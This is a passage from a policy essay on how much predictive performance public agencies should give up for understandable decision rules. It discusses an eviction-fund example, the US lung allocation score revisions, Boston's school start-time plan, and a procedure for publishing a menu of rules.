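Another reply, from the philosopher Maya Krishnan, is that analysts can find discrimination by comparing results between groups, without explaining the model. The Swiss training programmes support her view, since reading the trees' questions was not enough to reveal how closely their assignments tracked sex and nationality. But finding discrimination is only one reason to want a rule people can understand.

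Buijsman challenges London's reasoning on its own terms by pointing out that an accurate AI system does not guarantee accurate decisions. In one experiment he cites, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time with the advice and 55.5 per cent without it, because they usually stuck to their own answer when the system disagreed. In another experiment, recruiters with a very accurate assistant did worse than those with a less accurate one, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

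An agency that plans to have officials review a network's decisions should therefore measure the results after that review. If officials often override the network when it is right, an understandable rule sacrifices less performance than the simulation suggests. This argument no longer applies when the network's decisions take effect without review, and Buijsman accepts that it does not rule out an opaque system that still produces better results.

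His own proposal is to keep opaque AI at a distance from the final decision. He describes a hospital system that suggests which tests to run on a patient who may have sepsis. Doctors then diagnose the patient from the test results and can explain the diagnosis without mentioning the AI. He also describes an insurer that automatically pays claims with a high enough score and sends the rest to employees, so a person can explain every refusal.

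The eviction fund could similarly use its network to identify tenants at risk, whom the city would then invite to apply. The published tree would determine who gets help. This might prevent some of the six extra evictions, if some of those tenants qualify under the tree but would not have applied. It would not help tenants whom the tree wrongly refuses.

The case for explanation is strongest for a minimum level, which gives people enough information to find mistakes and challenge them. An agency should not give that up to improve average performance. Above the minimum, legibility is one benefit among several. It matters more when people can change their plans in response to the rule, and less when they mostly can't, as with kidney matching. It is also harder to justify when the lost performance means deaths rather than slightly longer queues. These are value judgements, so it matters who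 makes them.

### How an engineer can decide by default

Often nobody makes the decision openly. An analyst who fits a decision tree has to limit its size, usually through a single setting such as the maximum depth. Suppose the eviction fund's trees perform as follows:

| Maximum depth | Leaves | Evictions prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 122 |
| 3 | 8 | 134 |
| 4 | 16 | 136 |

If an analyst sets the tree's depth to 2 because short trees look better on a slide, twelve more households lose their homes each year. A depth of 4 saves two more households than the eight-leaf tree would, but many tenants cannot work out their own result from it. Neither choice looks like a policy decision in the program's code, and officials who are sent only one tree will not know that there was a choice.

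Leaving the choice to the software is still a decision about the trade-off. A common procedure tries several tree depths and keeps the one that performs best on test data, which gives legibility no weight. It would pick depth 4 here, or a deeper tree if one scored even slightly higher.

Other programs subtract a penalty for each leaf and choose the tree with the highest value of

evictions prevented − λ × number of leaves

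Here λ is the number of additional evictions the program will accept to make the tree one leaf smaller. Setting λ means deciding how much a shorter rule is worth, although analysts normally treat it as a technical setting. Going from four leaves to eight prevents 12 more evictions, or 3 per extra leaf. Going from eight to sixteen prevents 2 more, or 0.25 per extra leaf. The program therefore picks the eight-leaf tree for any λ between 0.25 and 3.

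This calculation can also show how much a disagreement affects the choice of rule. Two council members who disagree by a factor of ten about the value of a shorter rule might still choose the same tree. If small changes in λ change the result, the council should compare the options itself.

### Five possible deciders

The developer could decide how much performance to give up to make the rules understandable, but so could an elected legislature, an agency, a court or a citizens' panel. The table compares them, and "legislature" there includes city councils. Its entries are general judgements, and particular institutions will differ.

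| Decider | Legitimacy | Competence | Exposure to capture | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Strongest; voters can remove its members | Good on values, weak on technical detail | Lobbying and pressure from well-organised groups | Months to years |
| Agency | Borrowed from the legislature | Best placed to understand both the programme and the tests | Regulated industries, vendors and its own convenience | Weeks to months |
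| Court | Strong for enforcing legal limits, weak for choosing policy | Good on rights and procedure; sees mainly the case before it | Low | Often years, and only after someone sues |
| Citizens' panel | Resembles the public but answers to no voters | Good on values once members have heard the evidence | Depends on who writes the question and picks the experts | Months, including recruitment |
| Developer | None of its own | Best on the method, weak on the programme | Its own commercial interest | Immediate |

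A court is the least suitable body to choose the trade-off. It has an important role in striking down rules that breach a legal duty, but it has no good way to decide that six evictions are acceptable and ten are not.

An agency knows most about the programme, but it also has its own interests. A short rule is cheaper to administer and leads to fewer disputes, so officials may accept a loss in performance that harms only claimants. Or they may favour an opaque rule because it is harder to challenge. A legislature is less exposed to these temptations, but it cannot vote on technical details such as the depth of every decision tree.

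A citizens' panel can help when the options divide people, but whoever organises it keeps a good deal of power. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a jury of about 20 Brussels residents who considered how an AI system should share out electricity during a shortage. Unlike the UK juries, this one considered a general rule. The jurors ranked types of household and the values that should guide the system, and set conditions for its use.

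The jury met for eight hours on each of three days, and many jurors dropped out. It also used a method designed to work out how to introduce a technology well, which gave jurors little chance to ask whether to use it at all. Pop Stefanija and Heyman criticise their own jury for narrowing the problem in this way. A panel on the eviction fund would have the same weakness if the city showed it three trees and left out the option of paying landlords directly.

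The most sensible arrangement is for the elected body to set the objective and a limit on how much performance it will give up for an understandable rule, and for the agency to choose a rule within that limit. A panel can advise on the limit before the vote. The developer supplies the options, including ones it would not choose.

### The US lung allocation score

The US system for allocating donated lungs comes close to this division of work. Since 9 March 2023, it has ranked candidates by a composite score, a weighted sum of six attributes: expected survival without a transplant, expected survival after one, closeness to the donor hospital, difficulty of finding a compatible donor, being a child, and having donated an organ. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes how analysts helped a committee of volunteers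 from the clinical and patient communities set the weights.

A simulator built on records from 2009 to 2011 could estimate the deaths and travel distances that any set of weights would produce, but it was slow. The analysts worked around this in four steps:

1. They drew many sets of weights at random and simulated each one.
2. For each outcome, they fitted a simple approximation, such as deaths ≈ β₁w₁ + … + β₆w₆ + γ, where w₁ to w₆ are the weights.
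3. They had a program find the weights with the fewest predicted deaths within certain limits. For example, the median lung could travel no further than before, and gaps in transplant rates between age groups, sexes, heights and blood groups could not widen.
4. They moved one limit, solved the problem again and repeated this to trace a curve.

An interactive dashboard let users set their own targets and see the resulting weights within seconds. The most important curve plotted deaths on the waiting list against travel distance, and it bent where closeness had a weight of about 10 per cent. Below that weight, lungs travelled further but hardly any fewer people died, while above it deaths rose quickly. The committee chose 10 per cent. In simulation, some policies on the curve led to over 100 fewer deaths a year than the old policy for the same travel distance.

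The weights did not last. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the system, reported that organs were going to patients out of order more often, and that the rise coincided with the new score. It considered long-distance sharing part of the cause. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the allocation rules, asked its lung committee for a proposal within weeks.

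According to OPTN (2025) minutes, the committee considered three ways to give more priority to nearby patients, as well as the option of changing nothing while it monitored the problem. Twelve members recommended no change. Members noted that out-of-order allocation was already falling and worried about children and short patients, who already wait longer. When the vice-chair asked for a fallback, nine members chose to raise the weight on closeness to 15 per cent with a new distance scale, and three abstained. In simulation, this cut the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles. Simulated deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but within the margin of error.

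Three days later the Board adopted the 15 per cent weight as an emergency measure. OPTN (2025) records a vote of 30 to 2. The change took effect in May 2026, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group that opposes it. The weights before and after, from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, are as follows:

| Part of the score | From 2023 (%) | Changed weights (%) |
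|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 15 | 14.17 |
| Children and past living donors | 25 | 23.61 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

A shift of five points can decide who gets a lung. Suppose Ana earns 60 per cent of the points available for everything except closeness, and 40 per cent of those for closeness. Ben lives nearer and earns 54 and 90 per cent. Under the 2023 weights, Ana scores 54 + 4 = 58 and Ben 48.6 + 9 = 57.6, so Ana gets the offer. Under the new weights, she scores 51 + 6 = 57 and he scores 45.9 + 13.5 = 59.4. (This ignores the new distance scale.)

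Anyone can do this sum because the weights are public. Critics can also dispute a specific weight, which they could not do with a neural network. In a comment on OPTN's page, Neeraj Sinha objected that the points for blood type had fallen from 5 to 4.7222. He wrote that OPTN had raised them in September 2023, after transplants for people with type O blood dropped unexpectedly.

The score is still only partly legible. A patient can see what counts and by how much, but the survival estimates come from statistical models, and her place in the queue depends on where the donor is and who else is waiting. The case also doesn't show how much performance, if any, is lost by keeping the rule legible. The analysts searched for the best six weights in a sum whose form was already fixed, and the curves don't compare that sum with an unrestricted policy, so a more complex rule might save many more lives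 or hardly any more.

The analysts' curve did not settle the trade-off, even for people who accepted it, because it did not measure an aim the Board was pursuing, which was to keep to the order of the list. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Understanding Recent Lung Allocation Policy Updates* includes a letter, supported by 17 other groups, which complains that the Board overrode its experts and did not make clear whether the public would have a say. Government representatives had told the committee that skipping patients on the list was itself a widespread harm. Both concerns were reasonable, but the public could comment formally only after the Board had voted.

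### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston tried to adopt optimised school start times. The city staggers its start times so that one bus can serve several schools. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including Dimitris Bertsimas, who also worked on the lung score, developed an algorithm to choose start times and bus routes together. The School Committee approved the aims, which included later starts for teenagers. In December the district announced a schedule that would have changed the times at more than 80 per cent of schools and started some elementary schools at 7.15 am. Parents protested, and the district withdrew the plan before the end of the month.

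Parents could look up their school's time in the schedule and see what it meant for work, childcare and sleep, but not why their school got 7.15 when another did not. When an optimiser weighs thousands of bus journeys together, there may be no short explanation for one school's time, except that the total result was better.

A 7.15 start is unwelcome whether a computer or a committee chose it, so the Boston protest does not prove that the public rejects rules it cannot understand. Legibility probably made the protest faster, because the families who stood to lose found out at once. That is uncomfortable for officials but useful to the public. If the same burden had been hidden in a network that assigned bus places one child at a time, families might have taken months to notice the pattern.

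The protest is also poor evidence about what most families wanted, because parents facing a much worse schedule had a much stronger reason to attend a meeting than parents facing a slightly better one. To find out how many buses and how much money a simpler approach would require, the district would have had to compare its schedule with a rule such as "all high schools start at 8.30 and all elementary schools at 7.45 or 9.15", and report the differences. Parents could then have argued about whether a schedule with fewer very early starts was worth the extra cost.

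### A workable procedure

The agency should begin by publishing a menu of rules, before anyone has committed to one. For the eviction fund, with invented figures that continue the earlier example, the menu might look like this:

| Rule | Evictions prevented per year | Extra evictions compared with the network | Test readers who could work out their own result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | 100 | 40 | 88 in 100 |
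| Tree with 4 leaves | 122 | 18 | 91 in 100 |
| Tree with 8 leaves | 134 | 6 | 84 in 100 |
| Tree with 16 leaves | 136 | 4 | 68 in 100 |
| Neural network | 140 | 0 | None without a calculator |

The table should come with the full text of each rule, the margins of error and the groups that would lose most. The menu gives numbers of people because readers may misjudge percentages. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* reports doubts about whether survey participants had understood trade-offs given as percentages. The researchers ran a second experiment with absolute numbers and concrete consequences.

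An agency that wants the eight-leaf tree could still steer readers towards it by listing it alongside bad alternatives or leaving the network off the menu. An outside analyst with access to the same data and simulator should therefore be able to add an option. The public should see the menu while the decision is still open, which did not happen with the lung weights in 2025.

The city should also name who will decide before the results are known, because officials who have seen the figures may pick whichever body is likely to agree with them. The council could resolve, for example, that the housing department may adopt a legible rule if it leads to at most eight more evictions a year than the best available policy. The department could then choose the eight-leaf tree without the council's approval. If the best legible rule led to 15 more evictions, the decision would go back to the council.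 The resolution should say what happens if the council's advisers disagree with the choice, and require written reasons for overruling them.

The last step is to schedule a review, preferably two. At the lung committee's meeting, a government representative said that data on the effects of a change would take about two months. A representative of the transplant registry replied that deaths on the waiting list are too rare to show a clear change so soon, and that patients might first become sicker while they waited. An early review can be used to check for quick signs of harm, such as a jump in refusals for one group. A later one, perhaps after two years, can be used to measure the outcome the rule is meant to improve.

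The later review should include a new search for a better reference policy. If a new network could prevent 155 evictions, keeping the eight-leaf tree would leave 21 preventable evictions a year instead of 6, and the council has agreed only to the smaller number. The analysts should also look for a better short rule, which may have become easier to find too.

Finally, the resolution should say what happens if nobody acts by the review date. The Board's emergency change to the weights in the lung score expires twelve months after it took effect unless the Board adopts a permanent version after public comment. A hardship fund cannot let its only rule expire, because tenants would then have no rule to apply under, so the council should name the rule that takes over.
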